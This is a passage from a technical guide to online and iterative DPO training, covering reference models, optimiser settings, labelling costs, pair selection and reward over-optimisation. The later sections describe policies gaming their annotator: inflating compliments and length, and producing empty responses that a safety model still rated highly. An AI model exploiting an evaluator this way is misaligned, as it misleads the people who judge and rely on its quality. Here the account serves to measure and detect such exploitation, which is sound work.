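Their explanation is that DPO's loss flattens as the margins grow. If the chosen responses have started to lose probability by then, training can do little to reverse this until the margins are reset. In tests, a Pythia model did best with $\tau = 512$ or with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the reference model is on average less than one update behind the policy, so it hardly limits how far the policy can move in the long run.

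The risk appears when labels are noisy. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using each round's policy as the next reference model. They deliberately reversed some of the labels. Their own method instead uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far as the reference model. It learns the weights from preference pairs, with a term that discourages putting all the weight on one policy. The table shows win rates against the SFT model:

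| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Latest policy, round 2 | Latest policy, round 3 | Merged policies, round 2 | Merged policies, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |

Ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round when the labels were clean, but got worse in the third round when 10% of them were reversed. The drop of 1.8 points is small for a test of about 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from a different dataset the win rate fell by 6.3 points, from 57.4% to 51.1%. Merging didn't help when half the labels were reversed, because the labels then contained no information about which response was better.

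Merging past policies looks promising, but the comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of keeping the SFT model as the reference throughout. Dong and colleagues did this in their iterative recipe and saw steady gains over three rounds. A fixed reference model is the simpler place to start for chat, where labels are always somewhat noisy, but Meta's results favour updating the reference for mathematics with a reliable checker.

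### Diagnosing an unstable run

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training suddenly diverges | Adam makes large updates even when gradients are tiny | Raise Adam's epsilon |
| Responses to mathematics problems shrink to almost nothing | The policy exploits an early link between short and correct answers | Update the reference model at each refresh, and lower the learning rate |
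| Entropy keeps falling | Right-or-wrong rewards favour a narrow set of answers | No reliable remedy; check that accuracy is still rising |
| Reward rises, then collapses, between infrequent refreshes | The policy moves too far from the one that wrote the responses | Shorten the interval or lower the learning rate |
| Quality falls in later rounds | Label errors build up through the updated reference model | Go back to the best round, improve the labels, and fix or merge the reference model |

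Adam divides each parameter's average gradient $m$ by a measure of its recent size, $\sqrt{v}$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

When epsilon is very small, the size of the gradient nearly cancels out of the update. Suppose $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both $10^{-6}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the parameter moves by 99% of the learning rate, although the gradient is close to zero and may be mostly noise. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it moves by 1%. Lanchantin and colleagues used the larger value for mathematics and found that raising epsilon made sudden divergence less common. A larger epsilon also slows learning, but a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can offset this.

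The collapse in length happened in online DPO runs on mathematics with a fixed reference model, and faster training made it more likely. Early on, the policy's short responses were correct more often than its long ones, so the chosen responses tended to be short. In the collapsed run, the policy kept shortening its responses until its accuracy fell. When the reference model moved with the policy, responses grew gradually longer. It is unclear why the moving reference model prevents the collapse, since one would expect a fixed one to hold the policy closer to its original style. In chat training, the more common problem is that responses get longer because the annotator favours length.

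Entropy fell sharply on mathematics in all the online and semi-online runs, with both DPO and GRPO. It stayed level in the offline run, but this may be misleading because the measurement used the training responses, which the starting model had written. A developer should instead measure entropy on new responses from the current policy. The online and semi-online runs still ended with better accuracy than the offline one, so falling entropy isn't necessarily a reason to stop training. But it limits further progress, since a policy that always gives the same answer to a problem produces no pairs of correct and wrong responses.

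Several plausible remedies made no difference in the tests on mathematics:

- **An added likelihood term.** This rewards the policy for making the chosen response more likely. Its purpose is to stop chosen responses from losing probability, which was hardly happening in these runs.
- **Grouped pairs.** Pairing every correct response with every wrong one gave about the same result as one random pair. Adding the GRPO loss on top didn't help either.
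- **Entropy regularisation.** Lanchantin and colleagues tried four strengths of a bonus for higher entropy, and none kept it reliably stable.

Dividing the loss by the length of the response can make training less stable, as it did with GRPO. It weakens the gradient from long responses and so pushes the policy towards short ones.

### Training on chat and mathematics together

A run can be perfectly stable and still damage abilities that its reward doesn't measure. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues compared three ways to train on both tasks, using the reward model for chat and the answer checker for mathematics. GPT-4o judged the chat results:

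| Training | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

The order matters. Finishing with chat erased the policy's gains in mathematics and left it 14 points below the starting model on Math500. Finishing with mathematics recovered the lost accuracy, left the policy 7 points above the starting model on Math500 and, surprisingly, also raised the chat scores. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores rose because the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding questions.

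Extra prompts may explain much of the chat improvement in the last two rows, because those runs used 100,000 and 50,000 chat prompts, while the chat-only run used 1,000. The result for mathematics is clearer. With both kinds of prompt in every batch, accuracy on Math500 was only 1.4 points below that of the mathematics-only run. The batches contained two mathematics prompts for each chat prompt, because about half of the mathematics prompts produced no usable pair.

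## Planning the annotation budget

This formula gives the cost of a run that trains on $N$ pairs:

$$\text{cost} = N\,\big(q\,c_{\text{judge}} + k\,c_{\text{generate}} + c_{\text{train}}\big) + F$$

Here $q$ is the number of judgements per pair, and $k$ is the number of responses the policy generates per pair. The three $c$ terms are the prices of one judgement, one response and one pair's share of training. $F$ covers fixed costs, such as the labels used to train a reward model.

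### Pricing a run the size of OAIF's

OAIF trains for 2,000 steps with 128 prompts per step, which gives 256,000 response pairs. The policy generates 512,000 responses, and the annotator answers 512,000 queries if it judges each pair in both orders.

The price of a prompted annotator depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each query contains 300 tokens of instructions, a 200-token user prompt and two responses of 250 tokens each. The run then needs 512 million input tokens, which cost $512 for every dollar the provider charges per million. The verdict takes one output token. If the annotator writes 200 tokens of reasoning first, the run also needs 102 million output tokens, which usually cost several times as much per token as input. Scoring each response separately takes the same number of queries but only 384 million input tokens, because each query contains one response.

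For a self-hosted reward model, the best guide is the set of timings in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its online DPO run took 337 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 45 GPU-hours, to generate and score eight responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. That is about 512,000 responses, the same number as in 256,000 pairs. Training on the 64,000 pairs took another 58 minutes, so at the same rate, training on 256,000 pairs would take about 31 GPU-hours.

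People need about 4,270 hours at a minute per pair. The prices in this table are round figures for illustration, to replace with current quotes:

| Item | Quantity | Example price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap prompted annotator | 512 million input tokens | $1 per million | $512 |
| Expensive prompted annotator | 512 million input tokens | $5 per million | $2,560 |
| Human annotators, one per pair | 4,270 hours | $20 per hour | $85,300 |
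| Generating responses and scoring them with a reward model | 45 GPU-hours | $3 per hour | $135 |
| Training the policy | 31 GPU-hours | $3 per hour | $93 |

Paying people at the same rate to label 64,000 pairs for training the reward model would add about $21,300 to its apparently negligible cost. The generation figure is also optimistic for a step-by-step run, because Yang and colleagues generated responses in three large rounds, which uses the hardware more efficiently.

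Human labels cost hundreds of times as much as the computing, so almost any method that saves labels is worth trying. When a reward model provides the labels instead, generating the responses is a large part of the cost, and a method that generates many extra responses to avoid a few labels can make the run more expensive.

Buying labels in stages is safer than buying them all at once. A developer can label 16,000 pairs, then 32,000, then 64,000, and stop when a doubling brings no clear gain. Asghari and colleagues recommend plotting quality against the logarithm of the number of labels, because an ordinary scale hides differences between methods.

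### Generating fresh responses only for some prompts

Yang and colleagues' MetaAPO starts from a labelled offline dataset and uses a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to select which prompts need fresh responses. The network takes the log-likelihood that the policy's implicit rewards give to the existing label, $\log \sigma(\beta h)$, and outputs a weight $w$ between zero and one.

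1. For each offline pair, the network computes $w$. With probability $1-w$, the policy writes eight new responses to the prompt.
2. A reward model scores the new responses, and the best and worst become a second pair.
3. The policy trains on both pairs, with the loss $w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{offline}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}}$. Prompts without new responses drop out of this stage.
4. Every eight steps, the network itself trains to make the same weighted loss smaller, while the policy stays fixed.

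If $w$ is 0.3, for example, the prompt has a 70% chance of getting new responses, and the new pair then counts for 70% of the loss.

Yang and colleagues describe the network as estimating how much a prompt would gain from fresh responses, but the training rule in the last step moves weight towards whichever pair has the lower loss. This is the pair on which the policy already agrees more closely with the annotator. The rule may help by reducing the influence of wrong or confusing labels, but a low loss doesn't mean the policy has much to learn from a pair.

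They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and varied one part of the method at a time. The second column gives the number of fresh annotations as a share of what ordinary online DPO uses:

| Method | Fresh annotations | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 100% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| MetaAPO | 58% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Prompts below a fixed threshold | 53% | 42.9% | 40.7% |
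| Random half of the prompts | 50% | 38.5% | 37.3% |
| Every prompt | 100% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| MetaAPO with equal loss weights | 67% | 37.7% | 39.2% |

MetaAPO needed 42% fewer fresh annotations than online DPO and gave a better policy. Replacing its learned network with a fixed threshold on the same score worked almost as well on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer could try the threshold first. Weighting the two losses seems to matter more than choosing the prompts, since equal weights lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 5.5 points.

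The 42% figure excludes the 64,000 labelled pairs that MetaAPO starts from. Online DPO also needed those pairs in this experiment, because the reward model was trained on them. The labels that MetaAPO saved would have come from that reward model, so they were the cheapest labels in the run. The saving would be worth far more if people labelled the fresh responses, but the experiment didn't test this.

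Yang and colleagues also report that sampling time fell by 69%, from 337 minutes to 106. The 42% reduction in responses can't explain all of that drop. The whole run took 186 minutes instead of 395.

### Sampling pairs that teach more

PILAF keeps the labelling as it is and changes how the policy writes the responses. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, start from a mismatch between the DPO loss and the objective it is meant to serve. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two responses' implicit rewards and $\Delta^*$ the difference between their true rewards. The average DPO update on the pair is proportional to

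$$\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta) \approx \sigma'(\Delta)\,(\Delta^* - \Delta)$$

The gradient of the KL-penalised objective contains $\Delta^* - \Delta$ without the factor $\sigma'(\Delta)$. This factor is largest when the two implicit rewards are equal and shrinks as the gap between them grows, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs with a large gap. PILAF compensates by sampling those pairs more often.

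It uses two altered versions of the policy:

$$\pi^+ \propto \pi\,\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{\beta}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \pi\,\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{-\beta}$$

The version $\pi^+$ goes a little further in the direction in which training has already moved the policy, and $\pi^-$ goes a little way back towards the reference model. Half the pairs consist of two ordinary samples from the policy. The other half have one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$. In the exact form of the method, this mixture changes the frequency of a pair by a factor proportional to

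$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}\big) = \frac{1}{2\,\sigma'(\Delta)}$$

which cancels the unwanted factor. A pair with a gap of 2 in implicit reward appears 2.4 times as often, relative to a pair with no gap, as it would under ordinary sampling.

In practice, PILAF drops the normalising constants and applies the formula one token at a time. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the policy gives the first a probability of 60% while the reference model gives it 30%. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^+$ gives it 63% and $\pi^-$ gives it 57%. These differences are small, but they add up over a long response.

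Sampling a response from $\pi^+$ or $\pi^-$ requires running both the policy and the reference model, so a pair takes three units of generation on average instead of two. The number of labels per pair doesn't change.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. The final results below are the average reward from that model and the KL divergence from the reference model:

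| Training | Reward, ordinary sampling | Reward, PILAF | KL, ordinary sampling | KL, PILAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, second round | −10.16 | −9.80 | 35.2 | 25.0 |
| Online DPO | −4.96 | −4.88 | 21.5 | 15.4 |

In iterative DPO, PILAF matched the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training, which Feng and colleagues count as a 40% saving in annotation and computing. The saving applies only to the second round, because in the first round the policy equals the reference model and PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling. Over two rounds of equal size, the saving would be nearer 20%. Generation in the second round would take 90% of the original computing, because PILAF would need 60% as many pairs but 1.5 times the computing for each.

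In online DPO, the two methods reached nearly the same reward, but PILAF changed the policy less. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so it is unclear whether people would prefer PILAF's responses.

### Using fresh responses without labelling them

A developer who can't afford new labels can still use fresh responses to estimate the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. This requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to the policy's own samples. Offline DPO never makes this estimate, so the policy can drift on responses outside the dataset without penalty.

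HyPO (2024) fills this gap by adding a KL penalty to an offline preference loss and estimating the penalty from unlabelled samples. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses unlabelled samples to set the step size. Its method, online ComPO, gets the direction of each update from labelled offline pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model. It makes well over a thousand small random changes to the output layer, checks which ones raise the probability of the chosen responses and lower that of the rejected ones, and combines the results into one update.

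The policy then writes a few fresh responses. Let $\hat d$ be the average difference per token between their log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model. The step size is

$$\gamma_t = \frac{\gamma}{1 + \rho\,\max(\hat d - \tau,\, 0)}$$

Steps stay at full size until the policy moves further than the threshold $\tau$, then shrink. With $\rho = 10$, for example, exceeding the threshold by 0.1 halves the step.

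The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column adds a replay buffer, which revisits offline pairs that recently gave a usable direction:

| Model | DPO | With offline ComPO | With fresh samples | With replay as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 42.6% |

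The fresh samples added between 0.4 and 2.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs of offline ComPO on another model varied by almost a point, so the smallest gain could be noise. Chen and colleagues also didn't test a smaller fixed step, which might have done as well without any sampling. They prove a guarantee for a stricter version, which rejects any step that takes the policy too far, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version they ran.

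Both uses of unlabelled samples get more out of an existing dataset, but neither provides information about which of the policy's new responses are better. These results don't show how many fresh labels the two methods could replace.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection generates more candidates than the budget can cover and sends only the most promising pairs to the annotator. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves online DPO with the same number of labels.

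Their selection rule first ranks prompts by the policy's entropy, estimated from several sampled responses, and keeps those with the highest entropy. From these prompts, it then picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Although the method is called uncertainty-based, this second step selects pairs in which the policy's implicit reward strongly favours one response. The policy learns most from such pairs when the annotator prefers the other response. The comparison runs chose pairs at random.

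The policies were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run took 625 steps with batches of 64, and nearly every result is an average over three seeds. The annotators ranged from DeBERTa, an old and weak reward model, through the safety model Beaver and the much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2, to three versions of GPT-5. The same annotator then compared each trained policy with its SFT model. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning:

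| Task and annotator | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Test change, random | Test change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Llama | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| | Qwen3 | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| | Gemma | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama | 73.7% | 96.5% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| | Qwen3 | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| | Gemma | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
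| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| | Qwen3 | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| | Gemma | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| | Qwen3 | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| | Gemma | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | Llama | 96.1% | 91.5% | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| | Qwen3 | 89.0% | 87.7% | +0.8 | +2.6 |
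| | Gemma | 92.9% | 81.6% | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| | Qwen3 | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| | Gemma | 70.3% | 68.7% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
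| | Qwen3 | 74.3% | 63.1% | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| | Gemma | 77.3% | 62.1% | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama | 45.9% | 53.4% | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| | Qwen3 | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| | Gemma | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave a higher win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 annotator. Selection also increased the time for a cycle of generating, choosing and training from 9 seconds to 181.

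Selection prevented some collapses. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B lost 10 to 12 points on the standard tests with random pairs under Beaver and DeBERTa, and almost nothing with selected pairs. Results in these cases varied very widely between seeds, which suggests that one run in three failed badly while the others were mostly fine. Across the whole table, the average loss exceeded 9 points in six settings with random pairs and three with selected pairs. With Skywork on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B lost as much with selection as without it. Selection may therefore lower the risk of a collapse, but it doesn't remove it. Regular tests of general ability would catch the same failures at lower cost.

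The collapses also show that the annotator's own win rate can be misleading. Oh and colleagues report that some policies trained with DeBERTa had win rates above 90% despite losing more than 10 points on the standard tests. This finding must come from individual runs, because among their averages the largest loss with a win rate above 90% is 5.3 points. In at least one failed setting, however, a win rate was low enough to indicate a problem. The average and spread for Llama with DeBERTa on harmlessness are possible only if one of the three runs had a win rate of about 29%.

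A Gemma-2B run with Beaver is a clearer example. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. Meanwhile, its win rate rose above 70%, presumably because a safety model rates an empty response above a risky one.

### Why other studies found gains

Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier active methods needed two to five times fewer labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used as little as a sixth of the labels to match or beat datasets built by fixed rules. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Oh and colleagues, because the studies chose from different candidates.

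Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models from 12 families answer each prompt, then picked two of the answers for labelling. Answers from such different models vary widely in quality, so a careful choice can be much better than a random one. In online DPO, one policy writes all the candidates. They tend to resemble each other, and all of them are already relevant to what the policy does, so careful selection has less advantage over random selection.

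The studies also measured uncertainty differently. Oh and colleagues used the policy's own entropy and implicit rewards. Melikidze and colleagues, like Asghari and colleagues, trained a separate reward model with several output networks and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about the annotator's choice more directly than entropy does, since a policy's entropy can be high simply because a prompt has many good answers.

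Oh and colleagues also compared policies at the end of a fixed budget, while a claim about a sixth of the labels is about how soon a method reaches a given quality. A method could learn faster at first and still finish level with random selection. That can't explain the GPT-5 results, though, where the selection method finished behind random selection.

A later experiment supports the negative result. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Oh and colleagues' selection method on three other models of about 7 billion parameters, with Kimi-K3 as the annotator. At equal budgets, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about a tenth of a point for two models and lowered it by about the same amount for the third.

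Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no models above 7 billion parameters. Researchers also haven't agreed on what makes a pair informative. The theory behind PILAF implies that, other things being equal, a label's information about the reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that one response wins. This is 0.25 when the responses are evenly matched and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of winning, so close pairs should be best. But Melikidze and colleagues got their best datasets by looking for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. One possible reason for the difference is that close pairs help measure a reward precisely, while pairs with a clear winner give DPO labels that are more likely to be correct.

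### When people supply the labels

Selection's extra computing makes it unattractive with a cheap annotator but hardly matters with human annotators. If Oh and colleagues labelled 64 pairs per cycle, as their batch size suggests, selection added 2.7 GPU-seconds per label. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about 0.2 cents, roughly the price of a two-order judgement at $1 per million tokens, so selection would have to save more than half the labels to pay for itself. A human label that takes one minute at $20 per hour costs 33 cents, so saving 1% of the labels would be enough.

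However, lower overhead doesn't make selection effective. A developer with human annotators should first run a small trial, splitting the labels equally between selected and random pairs and training a policy on each half. People are also more likely to disagree about close pairs, so a rule that favours such pairs may need several raters for each one, which can use up the saving.

PILAF suits human annotation because the only work it adds is generation, and it needs no ranking of candidates. Another option is to divide the labelling between a trusted annotator and a reward model, as D2PO does. *CoAct* (2026) defines a setting in which the model labels pairs for a whole batch of prompts by itself and a trusted annotator labels only a small selected set, so that people's time goes where it is most useful.

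### Learning one person's preferences

Budgets are smallest when the aim is to fit a policy to a single user, who may be willing to make a few dozen comparisons but not thousands. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary methods of selecting pairs waste some of these comparisons, because the model's prediction for a pair can be uncertain even when the user's earlier choices already settle it.

MPG-DPO uses a cheap evaluator to score responses on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. For each choice the user makes, subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's gives a direction of change that the user likes. The user should also like any sum of these directions with positive weights.

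Suppose a user once accepted a loss of 1 point in clarity for a gain of 2 in accuracy, and another time preferred a response that was 1 point clearer and equally accurate. Adding the two changes gives a gain of 2 in accuracy at the same clarity, so there is no need to ask whether the user prefers that. But no positive combination of the two gives a gain of 1 in accuracy for a loss of 1 in clarity, so that trade-off is still worth asking about.

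For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. MPG-DPO removes any that are clearly worse than another under the user's known preferences, then has the user compare the pair on which those preferences conflict most. Because the user's choices can be inconsistent, it discards a new preference direction that strongly contradicts what it has already learned.

At equal budgets, MPG-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 to 1.7 points over plain online DPO. Some of that gain could come from the extra scores rather than from how it chooses pairs. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave other selection rules the same scores and starting data. MPG-DPO still beat the best of them by 1.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.2 on Mistral-7B.

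Language models played the users in these experiments and also judged the results. The gain over online DPO ranged from 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on which of three models played the user. A real person is likely to be less consistent, and may care about qualities such as tone or humour that none of the five scores measures.

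## Checking the trained model against the annotator's errors

Wherever the labels come from, the policy learns to produce what the annotator prefers, and every annotator overrates something, such as length or agreement with the user. Online training amplifies these errors because once an update makes an overrated feature more common, the annotator sees more of it in the next batch and rewards it again.

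Suppose 2% of the policy's responses open with a compliment to the user. The compliments add nothing, but between two otherwise equal responses, the annotator picks the one with a compliment 60% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy according to these labels multiplies the odds of a compliment by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, raising their share of responses from 2% to 54%. Labels that favour compliments also become more common, because the share of pairs with exactly one complimentary response rises from 4% to about half. Fresh sampling makes rare good answers more common in the same way.

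The KL penalty stops the rise at 54%. If the annotator always picked the compliment, or if the developer updated the reference model every round, the share would keep growing.

### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this damage requires knowing the true quality of the responses, and asking people to judge them often enough would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models. That model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

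With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence from the starting model | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 (peak) | 1.36 |
| 20 | 1.12 |
| 55 | 0 |
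| 100 | −1.51 |

Larger reward models and more labels made the fall gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also estimate the gain from refreshing the reward model. If a run covers the same distance in $k$ stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, the final score rises by $b\,d \log k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The gain comes from correcting errors that appear when the policy's responses become unfamiliar to the reward model. Refreshing doesn't help when the labels themselves are wrong, which is the main danger in OAIF, where the annotator judges every pair directly.

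Methods without a reward model have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes offline with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each. Win rates rose and then fell with KL divergence for all three losses, though IPO and the larger models were less affected. With a weak KL penalty, the best result often came within the first quarter of an epoch. The training loss was hardly related to the win rate, so it can't show where the peak is. Online training has a peak too, although Tang and colleagues found it was higher than the offline peak.

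More labels let the policy move further before quality falls, but not much further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the spread of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many labels therefore support only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises the maximum gain by 11%. A formula of this form closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

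The bound assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it suits a reward model trained once in advance better than labels collected during a run. A developer also cannot copy a safe KL value from another method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of $n$ samples for a similar improvement.

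### Finding the peak

Since no formula gives the peak in advance, a developer has to measure it. This takes a second judge, stronger than the annotator and never used in training:

1. Save the policy at regular intervals, for example every 100 updates.
2. Have each saved version answer the same held-out prompts, and estimate its KL divergence from the starting model on those answers.
3. Score the answers with the annotator, and have the held-out judge compare them with the starting model's.
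4. Plot both results against KL divergence, and keep the version that the held-out judge rates highest.

If the annotator's score rises while the judge's win rate stays level or falls, the policy is exploiting the annotator.

Choosing the version with the highest measured win rate also favours versions that were lucky in the measurement. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the chosen version will on average appear 3.4 points better than it is. The developer should therefore measure it again on new prompts.

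The size of a measured improvement depends heavily on the judge. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, the policy trained with fully online DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 83% on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but only a little over 60% with GPT-4o. Online and semi-online training scored well above offline training with both judges. A held-out judge is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a policy than for measuring how much it has improved.

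### Length bias and its correction

The annotator error that researchers have measured best is a preference for longer responses. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed how large its effect can be by changing only the instructions to the model under test. GPT-4 Preview won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

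Their correction, which produces the length-corrected win rates in earlier sections, fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s_\Delta}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the model, and $\psi\gamma_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s_\Delta$ is its standard deviation. The length-corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the prompt term is ignored and a response is one standard deviation longer than its opponent, the judge prefers it 69% of the time, but the corrected figure is 55%.

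After the correction, GPT-4 Preview scored 41.9% and 51.6% with the two instructions. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction works least well when a policy's responses are far longer than the opponent's on every prompt, because the length term then hardly varies and the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The fitting procedure also discourages large values of $\phi$, so some of the benefit of length counts as quality.

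Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, may have run into this. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for three rounds with a reward model as the annotator. Ordinary iterative DPO produced responses averaging about 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Preview's. Their method, iLR-DPO, adds a length term to the loss:

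$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.02$ per token, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 inside the brackets. At the start of a round, this lowers the pair's weight in the update from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won. When the longer response won by 200 tokens, the weight is only 0.02, so the method also nearly ignores many cases where the extra length was useful.

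| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
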